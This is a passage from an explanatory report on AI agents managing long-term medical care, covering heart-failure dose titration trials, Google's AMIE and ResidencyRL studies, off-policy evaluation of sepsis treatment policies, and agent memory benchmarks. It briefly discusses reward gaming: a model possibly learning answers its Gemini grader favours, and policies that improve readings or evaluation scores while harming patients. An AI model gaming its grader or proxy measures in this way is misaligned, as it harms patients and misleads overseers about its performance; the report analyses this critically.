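Most patients in ordinary care don't reach these doses. Greene, Butler and colleagues reported in 2018 on CHAMP-HF, a registry of 3,518 American outpatients with this kind of heart failure. Of the patients taking an ACE inhibitor or a closely related drug, 17% were on the target dose, as were 28% of those taking a beta blocker. Of those eligible for all three titrated classes, 1% were on target doses of all three. Some patients can't tolerate higher doses, but that is very unlikely to explain all of the other 99%.

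STRONG-HF, a trial that Mebazaa, Davison and colleagues published in The Lancet in 2022, gives a better idea of what is possible. They randomly assigned 1,078 patients in 14 countries who had recently been in hospital with heart failure to either usual care or a much faster schedule than the one above. Doctors following the fast schedule aimed for full doses within two weeks of discharge and saw each patient four times in two months, with an examination and blood tests each time.

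By day 90, 55% of the fast group were on full doses of an ACE inhibitor or similar drug, compared with 2% of the usual-care group. The figures were 49% and 4% for beta blockers, and 84% and 46% for spironolactone and similar drugs. Within 180 days, 15.2% of the fast group had died or gone back into hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% of the usual-care group, so the faster schedule spared about one patient in twelve from one of these events. More of the fast group had side effects (41% against 29%), but serious ones were about equally common in both groups.

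Doctors in both groups could prescribe the same drugs, so Mebazaa and colleagues were comparing two policies rather than two treatments. This is unusual, and it makes the trial a good benchmark for any kind of planner. One weakness is that patients and doctors knew which group they were in. Another is that the trial stopped early because the difference was so large, which tends to exaggerate an effect. The extra visits may also have helped in ways unrelated to the doses. Dapagliflozin and related drugs entered the guidelines only while the trial was running, so it provides little evidence about the fourth drug.

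The usual-care doctors probably knew enough to write the schedule, since guidelines had recommended titration for years and the steps fit on one page. Their patients stayed on low doses because nobody arranged the next visit, or because the patient felt well and the doctor saw no reason to change anything. An AI system that can recite the schedule has therefore solved the easier part of the problem, although developers have begun to build agents that do the titration.

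### Written cases

Tests of AI treatment planning have mostly used written cases. In a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 92 physicians five written management cases. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, along with their normal references, and half had only the references. Graders marked the answers against a rubric that expert physicians had agreed on in advance. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 on its own scored about as well as the physicians who used it.

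A 2024 preprint from the team behind the o1 emergency-room study tested o1-preview on the same five cases and reported a median score of 86%. GPT-4 had scored 42%, doctors with GPT-4 41%, and doctors with ordinary references 34%. The gap of over 50 points between o1-preview and doctors with ordinary references is hard to take at face value. This kind of rubric gives marks for each relevant consideration, and a model that writes at length will mention more of them than a doctor in a hurry. Five cases are also very few. But GPT-4 can write at length too, and o1-preview doubled its score, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

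In the notation above, written cases test π(*h*ₜ) at a few histories that the examiners chose, and the answer does not affect what comes next.

### AMIE's three visits

The closest test of planning over several months is a study of Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). The study appeared as a preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), and Nature published the final version, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026), in June.

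AMIE consists of two agents. One chats with the patient and replies within seconds. It carries a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan from one visit to the next. The other agent works on the plan. It searches 627 guideline documents from NICE and from BMJ Best Practice, a British reference service for doctors, and reads about six of them in full. It writes four draft plans, merges them into one and cites the guidelines behind its recommendations. The whole process takes about 80 seconds, according to the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026).

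The supplement includes a sample plan for an invented patient whose headaches and high blood pressure are caused by a rare, undiagnosed adrenal tumour. AMIE orders hormone tests, suggests a scan if they point to the tumour, refers him to a surgeon if the tumour is confirmed, and books a visit in one to two weeks to go over the results. The plan is a small policy, with branches that depend on results AMIE doesn't have yet. The researchers acknowledge that it leaves out genetic testing.

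For the study, clinicians in Canada and India wrote 100 cases, 20 in each of five specialties, from cardiology to neurology. Each case had three visits. Trained actors played every case twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians, without being told which was which. Both AMIE and the physicians could consult the guideline library. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing who had written them. The figures below come from the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the Nature paper and combine three specialists' ratings for each case, whereas the preprint had only one.

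| Share of plans rated favourably (AMIE / physicians) | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate overall | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Recommended appropriate treatments | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |
| Free of significant error | 96% / 90% | 96% / 91% | 98% / 89% |
| Avoided inappropriate tests | 91% / 82% | 91% / 86% | 88% / 90% |
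| Chose applicable guidelines | 91% / 87% | 92% / 94% | 91% / 92% |

AMIE's lead in the first three rows is too large to put down to chance at every visit. In the other three rows, the only difference that large is in significant errors at visit 3. The physicians' plans were rarely dangerous, but more often left out a treatment or described it vaguely, much as the agents did in the simulated emergency shift.

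Some of that vagueness may come from the questionnaire format. A doctor who types "start an antibiotic" would still have to pick a drug and a dose in a real clinic. Palepu and colleagues point out that ordering software there often fills in the dose. They expected such software to help AMIE, but it would also help the physicians, who had more room to improve on this measure.

The researchers also wrote 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, based on official American and British drug references. On the questions pharmacists considered harder, AMIE got 50.6% right from memory and 57.9% when it could look things up. A group of six physicians scored 41.5% and 47.8%. On the easier questions, the differences could be due to chance. All scores were low, partly because the researchers had kept only questions that Google's Gemini model got wrong without the reference text.

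### Days instead of months

The cases were written with weeks or months between visits, but in the study the visits were about two days apart, and never less than 24 hours, so a typical case was over in about four days. Everyone had instructions to act as if the longer time had passed. Palepu and colleagues think the short gap helped the physicians, who had less time to forget the patient. The advantage was probably small, because the physicians could take notes and reread the full transcripts of earlier visits.

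The scripts matter more, because nothing AMIE or the physician prescribed at visit 1 could change what happened at visit 2. Each case had a script that set in advance how the patient's symptoms would change, how the patient would respond to treatment, and what the tests would show by visits 2 and 3. The script was the same for AMIE and the physician. If a physician chose a different drug from the one the script was based on, the actor would presumably have had to report the effects of a treatment the patient never took.

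In symbols, *s*₂ did not depend on *a*₁. The study is a fair test of whether AMIE can revise a plan when new information comes in, and AMIE did so at least as well as the physicians. But two plans that would have led to very different blood pressures after three months would have been followed by the same second visit, so the specialists had to judge each plan by how sensible it looked. Schaekermann (2026), in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*, presents the work for Google as a move from single conversations to "long-term disease management". The cases did follow patients over time, but AMIE's decisions had no effect on what happened to the patients later.

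### What the referees objected to

Nature's referees reviewed the paper over several rounds. One anonymous referee, a physician, doubted that the 21 doctors were a fair standard. The researchers had supplied two complete cases, and in the one about rheumatoid arthritis, the doctor jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. The referee showed the case to other physicians, who also found it concerning. The researchers replied that they had picked the two cases to show strengths and weaknesses on both sides, that doctors vary in real practice too, and that consistency is one thing that sets AI apart.

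The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that these doctors were typical. They had a median of nine years' experience after residency, but they were treating actors by text chat and then filling in long forms, which few doctors do in their normal work. The comparison with physicians is therefore weaker evidence than AMIE's own ratings, which would be high whichever doctors it was compared with.

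The same referee complained that nobody outside Google could check the cases. The researchers first released a list of the conditions and two full examples. In a later round, the referee wrote that reading the examples had made them more wary. The researchers eventually agreed to release all 120 scenarios, including 20 they had used only for development.

Another referee asked whether it was fair to judge doctors in India and Canada against British guidelines. The researchers conceded that the doctors may not have known the guidelines well, but pointed out that they had access to them throughout and unlimited time after each consultation. The ratings partly support this defence. At visits 2 and 3, the doctors picked applicable guidelines slightly more often than AMIE, so they could evidently find the right document. Yet only 75% and 79% of their treatments matched the guidelines, compared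 with 93% and 97% of AMIE's. Habits from practising in their own countries may explain part of that gap, but are less likely to explain missing doses.

This referee also noticed that the preprint gave *p* < 0.001 for a difference between 100% and 98%. With 100 cases, that is a difference of two, for which the exact test gives *p* = 0.5. The researchers traced the mistake to a software fault that had affected five of their 45 tests. After they fixed it, two of the five differences were no longer significant, but the main results did not depend on them.

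The most informative objection was about where AMIE's ability came from. At the referee's request, the researchers reran the study on twelve versions of the system, with simulated patients and automatic grading. Adding the planning agent generally improved the scores, but an ordinary newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better on many measures than the specially trained Gemini 1.5 Flash inside AMIE. On the American medication questions, with the reference text available, GPT-5 scored 76.3%, the same as a version of AMIE using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cheng-Kuang Wu, a referee who signed his reports, concluded in the *Peer Review File* that newer base models were the main source of improvement. If he is right, the published ratings probably understate how well current models would plan in the same cases.

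The physician referee remained worried about AMIE's reasoning. For a patient with depression who was taking escitalopram, AMIE's working notes recommended teaching the patient the warning signs of heart attack and stroke, which had nothing to do with the case. The final plan left this out. When the referee asked how often such errors occur, the researchers said that checking more than 1,200 long sets of notes would take too much expert time. So nobody knows how many of AMIE's good plans are based on faulty reasoning. Sound reasoning matters more for a policy than for a single answer, because it determines what the system does when the patient's results don't fit the plan.

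### Training on simulated patients

A later Google project, ResidencyRL, from August 2026, trains a model to handle a whole consultation. The method is reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, plays the doctor in generated cases, about 57,000 in all, and a second copy plays the patient. A consultation can run to 60 messages and eight other actions, such as submitting a diagnosis or a management plan. A separate model then grades it:

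*R* = 3 × (2*D* + 3*M* + *I* + *C* + *N* + *S*) / 9 − penalties

Each letter is a score between 0 and 1: *D* for diagnosis, *M* for management, *I* for taking the history, *C* for communication, *N* for the written notes and *S* for style. Management has the largest weight, a third of the total, and covers urgency, tests, treatment, follow-up, safety and the overall quality of the plan. Penalties apply to things like dangerous behaviour and badly formatted submissions.

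In one training case, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips and mentions that she takes "a blood pressure pill". The simulated patient is told to name the drug only if the doctor asks. In response to the model's question, she says she started lisinopril two weeks earlier. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, like ramipril, and this swelling is a known and sometimes dangerous side effect. The model's plan is to stop the drug at once, send her to an emergency department in case her airway closes, switch her to another type of blood pressure drug, and have her own doctor see her within 24 to 48 hours.

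On AMIE's three-visit benchmark, training raised the model's score for management reasoning from 80.1% to 88.4%, and its score for communicating with patients from 83.7% to 92.2%. Liévin and colleagues did not train it on that benchmark, so the gains did not come from learning the cases. These scores are not on the same scale as the specialists' ratings of AMIE and the physicians. Since both the simulated patients and the grader are Gemini models, the trained model might also have learned to give answers that Gemini models rate highly. But when doctors compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which came from the trained model, they preferred its management plan in 75.3% of them, so at least part of the improvement is also apparent to doctors.

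Liévin and colleagues call this long-horizon training, and it is long compared with that of earlier medical chatbots, many of which trained on ten or twelve turns. But the horizon is still only one conversation. The grader compares the treatment plan with the facts of the case, and the simulator does not model how the treatment affects the patient's body. In the case of the swollen lips, training stops once the model submits its plan. The model has therefore practised writing good plans thousands of times without ever having to adjust a treatment because of its effects, for example by halving a dose after its own prescription raised a patient's potassium.

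## Handling feedback from the patient

After changing a dose, a doctor learns its effect from blood tests, measurements such as pulse and blood pressure, and what the patient reports. Much of this feedback is delayed. Spironolactone raises potassium within days, but its effect on survival takes months or years to show, and then only in a large group of patients. The feedback is also noisy, because two potassium readings from a patient whose treatment hasn't changed can differ by a few tenths of a unit. It is incomplete, because the clinic doesn't learn what happens between visits unless the patient calls. It is often confounded, meaning that something other than the treatment could have produced the same result.

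### One high potassium reading

The woman with heart failure had a potassium of 4.4 when she left hospital and 5.7 in week 3, a week after her doctor added spironolactone. Too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so the doctor can't ignore the result. The new drug is the obvious explanation, but there are other possible causes.

| Possible cause | What would point to it | What it calls for |
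|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone on top of ramipril | A second test is also high, her kidneys are steady, and nothing else has changed | Halve spironolactone and test again about a week later |
| Another drug, such as ibuprofen or the antibiotic trimethoprim | She started taking it after her last visit | Stop or replace that drug and test again |
| Diet, especially salt substitutes made of potassium chloride | She began using one when someone told her to eat less salt | Stop the salt substitute and keep the heart drugs |
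| Failing kidneys | Creatinine is climbing, perhaps after days of vomiting or diarrhoea | Treat the cause, and pause spironolactone and often ramipril |
| A spoiled sample | The laboratory reports damaged blood cells, or a fresh sample is normal | Change nothing |

More than one row can apply, and the clues can be ambiguous. Ramipril often raises creatinine slightly, so a 20% rise might be the drug's expected effect or the start of kidney failure, and the doctor may need a later test to tell which. If her potassium is 5.7 and she feels well, there is usually time to repeat the test before changing anything. At 6.5 she would need hospital treatment straight away, and doctors would look for the cause afterwards.

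Suppose the doctor halves the patient's spironolactone and also tells her to throw out the salt substitute, and a week later her potassium is 4.7. She is safe, but nobody knows which change helped, or whether the first sample was spoiled. She may then stay on half the dose of a drug that prolongs life, when stopping the salt substitute would have been enough. Changing one thing at a time would have taught the doctor more, but left the patient at risk for longer.

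Acting too fast can also lead to mistakes. Spironolactone keeps working for a few days after a dose, so a test result could still be high the morning after the dose is reduced, and a doctor who reacted to that result might stop the drug altogether.

Several clues are missing from the numbers in a health record. An AI agent that finds the 5.7 result has to ask about ibuprofen and salt, and check for the laboratory's comment on the sample, before applying the rule about halving the dose.

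### A patient who has stopped taking the tablets

Suppose the patient stopped taking all her tablets in week 3 because they made her dizzy, and she hasn't told the doctor because she doesn't want to disappoint him. In week 6 her potassium is 4.4, her blood pressure 126/78 and her pulse 85, all close to where they were before treatment. The doctor thinks she is tolerating the drugs well and could take higher doses, so he plans to raise her bisoprolol.

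The doctor is now raising the dose of a drug that the patient isn't taking. This does no direct harm until she is admitted to hospital for something else and the nurses give her everything on her medication list. She then gets several drugs that lower blood pressure, at doses she was meant to reach in small steps.

The unchanged readings should make the doctor suspicious. Say that one in five patients in her position has quietly stopped. Say also that pulse and blood pressure fail to move in 80% of patients who have stopped and in 30% of those still taking the tablets. The probability that she has stopped is then:

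(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.4

At 40%, it makes sense to check whether she is taking her tablets before raising any dose. Pharmacy records would show whether she has collected them. Dapagliflozin makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, so a cheap urine strip that detects none would be a strong sign that she isn't taking it. The doctor can also ask how many tablets she missed last week, which is easier to answer honestly than whether she takes them all. If she is missing tablets because they make her dizzy, she needs a lower dose or a slower schedule, and if she can't afford them, she needs cheaper ones.

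### Learning from old records

A computer can't easily learn the best treatment policy from a large hospital's records, even though they cover more patients than any doctor treats in a career. The records show only what happened under the treatments doctors chose. Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, so aggressive treatment would appear to kill people in an analysis that ignored how sick the patients were.

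Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, describe an algorithm that made a version of this mistake. They trained it on intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Every four hours, the algorithm chose how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. It tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried, might work better.

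Statisticians can adjust for severity only as far as somebody recorded it. A doctor may give more fluid because a patient's skin looks grey, and the database may not include skin colour. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the data include every such factor.

A second problem is how to tell whether a new policy is any good without trying it on patients. Off-policy evaluation estimates the results of one policy from records of patients treated under another. The usual method gives each record an importance weight. Let π(*a*ₜ given *h*ₜ) be the probability that doctors choose action *a*ₜ after history *h*ₜ, and π′ the same probability under the new policy. The weight of a record is the product over all its steps:

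*w* = ∏ₜ π′(*a*ₜ given *h*ₜ) / π(*a*ₜ given *h*ₜ)

The estimate for the new policy is the average of *w* × *R* over all records, where *R* is the patient's outcome. Records that resemble what the new policy would do count for more.

Suppose a new policy always gives a single definite answer, and doctors agree with it half the time at each of 12 decisions. A record gets a weight of zero if the doctor departs from the policy even once, because the policy would never have taken that action. The share of records that follow the policy throughout is 0.5¹², or 1 in 4,096, and each of those records has a weight of 4,096.

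Suppose there are 10,000 records, and *R* is 1 for survival and 0 for death. If three patients match and all survive, the estimated survival rate is 3 × 4,096 / 10,000, or 123%. If only two match and both survive, it is 82%. The method is correct on average over many datasets, but a hospital has only one. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records keeps the estimate from exceeding 100%, but it adds some bias, and the estimate still depends on two or three patients.

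A policy closer to normal practice is much easier to evaluate. If doctors agree with it 90% of the time, 28% of the records match it at every decision. Having fewer decisions also helps. The heart-failure schedule has six visits at which the doctor changes a dose, so at 50% agreement about 156 records in 10,000 would match. Slow outpatient care is therefore easier to evaluate than intensive care in this respect, although outpatient records usually show what the doctor prescribed and not what the patient took.

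Of the 3,855 test patients in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, 25 on average had a weight above zero. Those patients had stayed in intensive care for only about 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for patients in general, because a short stay leaves fewer chances for the policy's choices to differ from the doctors'. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often did matched only 167 patients. With one common estimator, the best-scoring policy was never to give fluids or vasopressors, because the only patients who matched it were well enough not to need them.

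### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from records also concerned sepsis. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described a system trained on intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. The system sorted patients into 750 states and every four hours chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It received a reward only at the end, +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

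The researchers then tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, with death in hospital as the outcome. Its value, estimated by off-policy evaluation, was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for doctors. Patients whose doses happened to match its recommendations had the lowest mortality.

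Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski and two of his co-authors, had published a paper a few months earlier that gives reasons to distrust both kinds of evidence. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose a learned policy recommended. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero, but this doesn't show that the policy works, because they got much the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. The sickest patients receive the largest doses, which are far from almost any recommendation.

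Jeter and co-authors (2019) criticized the system directly in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Among other things, they found that giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of their runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this estimate used only the healthiest patients, and that their own policy could not be benefiting from the same bias because it recommended more vasopressors, not fewer. They also objected that Jeter's team had built a different model, using a much smaller group of patients who had all received both drugs.

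The second objection seems fair. The first shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to withhold treatment, but its score could still be biased in some other way. Komorowski and colleagues argued that the system avoids rare treatments, since in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of doctors had chosen the action it recommends. But 5% is low for off-policy evaluation, because if one doctor in twenty agrees at each step, only 1 record in 8,000 still matches after three steps. In their reply, they also concede that little can be inferred where the system's policy differs from the doctors', and describe the system as "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses in a closed loop.

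The two sides also disagreed about which feedback to learn from. Jeter's team wanted faster signals, such as blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues preferred survival because treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes made survival worse. Blood pressure provides feedback within the hour, but a system that learns from it may learn to improve the reading while harming the patient. If the system learns from survival instead, it is hard to determine which of a dozen decisions affected the outcome.

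### Attempts since 2018

Much of the later work aims to learn more from the same kind of records. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a 2021 review of the methods, covers estimators that combine importance weights with a model's predictions. These vary less from one dataset to the next, but they still work poorly when few patients match. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presents an "AI Clinician II" that outscored the original on several estimates. One of these estimates capped the weight of a single patient's record at ten billion, which would do little to stop one patient from determining the result.

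*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) leaves out such estimates on the grounds that a policy of abandoning critical patients could score well. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) instead adds information about actions the doctor did not take. In a sepsis simulator, when that information was exactly right, 1,000 records had an effective sample size of about 994 after weighting. Real experts would have to guess what those actions would have led to, so their information would be less accurate.

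A narrower question may be more promising. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 14,453 patients to study a single decision, when to add vasopressin for patients already on another vasopressor. Their model recommended it for 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%, according to Lesnick's JournalFeed summary. After adjustment, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the model's recommendation. The study still compares patients whose doctors chose differently, perhaps for reasons that nobody recorded. The critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

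The problem has persisted through several generations of algorithms. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) adds a language model to explain each recommendation, but its evaluation still uses stored records, some from the database used to train the AI Clinician. Imperial College London has moved its sepsis tool closer to clinical use with an observational study that plans to enrol 15 patients, listed in FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*. Fifteen patients are enough to find faults in the software but far too few to measure an effect on deaths. A randomised trial of whole policies, like the STRONG-HF trial in heart failure, needs no importance weights because the researchers randomly assign the policy that each patient's doctor will follow.

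### What agents remember between visits

An agent with a good policy still needs the right history to apply it to. A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless software saves it and adds it to the model's input. The simplest method is to insert the patient's entire record every time. Other methods insert only the entries that best match the question, or a running summary.

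*MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods on LEMMA-Bench, a set of 188 multiple-choice questions about 91 real patients with long hospital histories. The average record spans 5.8 years and contains 2,125 laboratory measurements. Some questions require a single fact, some require values from several dates, and others require combining information from several medical specialties.

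| System | What the model gets to read | Correct | Wrong because of an outdated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The whole record | 70.5% | 16% |
| Zep | The 20 facts closest to the wording of the question | 73.1% | 19% |
| MemGPT | The latest facts and a summary of the rest | 61.1% | 16% |
| Mem0 | Facts chosen for relevance and recency | 38.1% | 37% |
| MDAgents | The shared record, read by one or more agents | 86.2% | 11% |
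| ClinicalAgents | The shared record, checked a second time | 91.5% | 5% |

The last column is each system's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that Chan and colleagues attribute to outdated information. Outdated information was the most common kind of error in five of these six systems, well ahead of made-up facts. One question was about a patient's most recent partial thromboplastin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. The answer was 38.6 seconds, but three systems gave 102.8, an earlier result from the same hospital stay. A doctor who believed the higher number might cut back a blood thinner that the patient needed.

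Chan and colleagues' system, also called MedCache, stores each fact with the time of the measurement, the time the result became available, and the period for which it remains valid. It then selects the facts that matter to the specialties involved. MedCache answered 93.6% of the questions correctly while processing about a quarter as much text as ClinicalAgents. It got four more questions right than ClinicalAgents, a difference that could easily be chance. In a separate run, removing the validity check cut MedCache's accuracy on questions about several dates from 93.5% to 71.7%, so the check does seem to matter.

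Filtering can also remove information the model needs. On LongHealth, a test based on long descriptions of invented patients, MedCache got 44% right, while a model that read all of the patient's documents got 82.5%. Chan and colleagues tested two fairly small open models and built their own versions of Zep, MemGPT and Mem0, so the table may understate what the best current systems can do.

The newest value isn't always the one to trust, either. The potassium of 5.7 supersedes the 4.4, but if the newer sample was spoiled, the 4.4 is closer to the truth. Some old facts, such as an allergy, never expire. An agent has to judge whether a value was ever right as well as whether it is current, and most of the questions in LEMMA-Bench test whether it is current.

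### Ninety days with a simulated patient

In *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested memory in daily conversations. They built 20 simulated users from real hospital records and had each talk to an agent for 90 days. The users report symptoms and measurements, ask for advice, and refer to things they mentioned up to 25 days earlier. The researchers' agent, HealthJev, has separate memory layers for lasting facts about a user, procedures that have worked, and records of individual episodes.

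A language model graded each day from 0 to 1. HealthJev averaged 0.668, and the next best system, MemoryBank, averaged 0.634. Memp, which keeps a memory between days, scored 0.502, slightly less than the 0.510 of an agent without one. Li and colleagues report very small *p*-values based on the 1,800 days, but days from the same user are not independent. HealthJev beat MemoryBank for 15 of the 20 users, which gives about *p* = 0.04 in a simple sign test.

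Of the users' 4,680 goals, 180 tested values that had gone out of date. For example, a user might ask on day 45 for a drug's current dose, which had changed on day 12. The paper gives no separate score for these goals, so HealthJev's higher average doesn't show that it handles old values better. All the scores also come from an AI judge, without any human ratings.

As in the AMIE study, the agent's advice can't change the course of the illness, because the users' medical histories come from the records. The test includes some misreported values, but none of its seven goal types involves a patient who has stopped taking her tablets without telling anyone.

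*A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers too often reduce long-term care to storing and retrieving past conversations. It calls for agents that follow up on unresolved problems and revise their own earlier assumptions. An agent that has noted "tolerates bisoprolol well" should withdraw that conclusion when it learns that the patient stopped taking the drug in week 3. It also has to find every later decision that relied on the mistake, so the correction takes more than replacing an old number with a new one.

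### Improving from one patient to the next

An agent that remembers this woman's potassium level will treat her better next month, but it may be no better at treating anyone else. A doctor who has treated hundreds of people with heart failure also learns which patients need an earlier blood test. Continual learning aims to let AI systems learn from experience in this way, so that they keep improving after their initial training without losing what they already know.

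One way to use a patient's feedback is to keep training the model on it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older knowledge. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin, Luke Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then retested it on other questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when they trained the whole model, but by 11% when they changed only the small parts of its memory most relevant to the new facts. The questions tested general knowledge and had definite answers, so the result is weak evidence about learning from patients.

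Another way is to leave the model unchanged and have it write down lessons. Asclepius, the agent from the simulated emergency shifts, rewrote its own manual between shifts, though this barely improved its performance on new shifts. HealthJev does something similar on six biomedical tasks, from reading images of the eye to answering questions about genes. After each practice case, it receives feedback on whether its answer was right and writes a lesson, and a smaller model decides whether to add the lesson to a library. With the finished library, HealthJev scored 13.3 percentage points higher on average than the same language model without it. Other language models also improved when they used the library.

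That comparison overstates the value of the lessons, because HealthJev also had tools that the plain model lacked. The largest gain, 31 points, was in predicting whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. When Li and colleagues used the library from the genetics task instead, the gain was still 29.5 points. Lessons about genes should be of little use in predicting readmissions, so most of the improvement probably came from the tools or from general advice on how to approach a question. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad lessons, the filter agreed with the reference labels only 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

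HealthJev also had an answer key for every practice case, which a clinic rarely has. Suppose an agent sees a potassium of 5.7, halves the spironolactone, and finds 4.6 a week later. It might record that halving the dose works. If the first sample was spoiled, the second would have been normal anyway, and the agent would apply a false lesson to the next patient.

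## Physical examination, procedures and care

Someone has to draw the patient's blood again to check whether the potassium reading of 5.7 was right. Her twelve-week schedule calls for eight blood tests. At each visit the doctor would also take her pulse and blood pressure, listen to her lungs, and press on her shins to see whether excess fluid leaves a dent. An AI agent can order all of this, but a device, a person or a robot has to do it.

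Her care takes a few hours of physical work in total. A patient recovering from a stroke may need far more. Suppose he can't move his left side and needs help six times a day with washing, dressing or getting to the toilet, for 15 minutes each time. That is 135 hours over 90 days, not counting therapy.

| Task | What a device or the patient can do | What needs a trained person | What a robot has done |
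|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring blood pressure, weight and glucose | Nearly all of it, at home | Looking into odd readings | Nothing needed |
| Examining the body | Show a rash or swelling on camera | Feeling the abdomen, testing strength and reflexes | Carried cameras and probes under a person's control |
| Drawing blood | Finger-prick samples for some tests | Samples from a vein | Drawn blood from most volunteers in a small study |
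| Imaging | The scanner takes the pictures | Positioning the patient | Moved the table or the detector |
| Giving drugs | Tablets, insulin and some other injections | Drips and riskier injections | Insulin pumps; a humanoid has picked out one pill |
| Operating | Nothing | All of it | Single steps, mostly in research |
| Dressing wounds, washing, helping someone walk | Relatives do much of this | Deep wounds, heavy lifting, therapy | Care of older people, only in trials |

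Leipheimer, Balter and colleagues (2019) tested a hand-held blood-drawing device that finds a vein by ultrasound and steers the needle into it. It succeeded in 87% of 31 volunteers. A trained person still had to hold the device against the arm.

### Home sensors and remote examination

Blood pressure readings that patients take at home are good enough for doctors to base treatment on. McManus, Mant and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 1,182 British patients with poorly controlled blood pressure to usual care, to measuring it themselves, or to measuring it and sending in the readings. Their doctors adjusted the drugs. After a year, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) was modestly lower than under usual care, by 3.5 millimetres of mercury in patients who only measured it and 4.7 in those who also sent in the readings.

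Rapid weight gain is a warning sign in heart failure, because two kilograms gained in a few days is usually fluid. Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues (2010) asked American patients to phone an automated system every day and report their weight and symptoms. Within 180 days, 52.3% of them had died or gone back into hospital, compared with 51.5% under usual care, and one in seven never used the system. Koehler and colleagues (2018) got a better result in Germany, where patients sent their weight, blood pressure, heart rhythm and oxygen level each day to a centre staffed around the clock by doctors and nurses. Deaths fell from 11.3 to 7.9 per 100 patients a year. The two trials enrolled different patients, which may explain part of the difference, but another likely reason is that staff at the German centre acted on bad readings the same day. An AI agent could plausibly do much of that work without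 physical contact.

Glucose sensors come closest to continuous feedback. Beck, Riddlesworth and colleagues (2017) studied 158 adults with type 1 diabetes who injected insulin. Long-term blood sugar, measured as the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, fell by 1.0 percentage point in those who wore a sensor and by 0.4 in those who relied on finger pricks. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, so its readings lag blood glucose by several minutes, and a patient who sleeps on it can set off a false alarm.

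None of these devices measures potassium. Finger-prick tests for it exist, but squeezing the finger can break blood cells and raise the reading. Broken cells may also have spoiled the sample in week 3.

A video call adds part of the physical examination. Demaerschalk and colleagues (2022) studied 2,393 Mayo Clinic patients who had a video visit and then saw a clinician in person about the same problem. The two diagnoses agreed for 86.9% of them. The sample excluded people whose problem the video visit settled, so agreement across all video visits might be higher. The study also measured diagnosis at one point in time, not care over months. The doctor can ask the woman with heart failure to press her own shin on camera, but will struggle to judge the height of the pulse in her neck, and can't hear fluid in her lungs unless she has a digital stethoscope and puts it in the right place. Over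 months, a remote doctor also misses problems that nobody was looking for, such as an ulcer on a foot that is never on camera.

### Surgery

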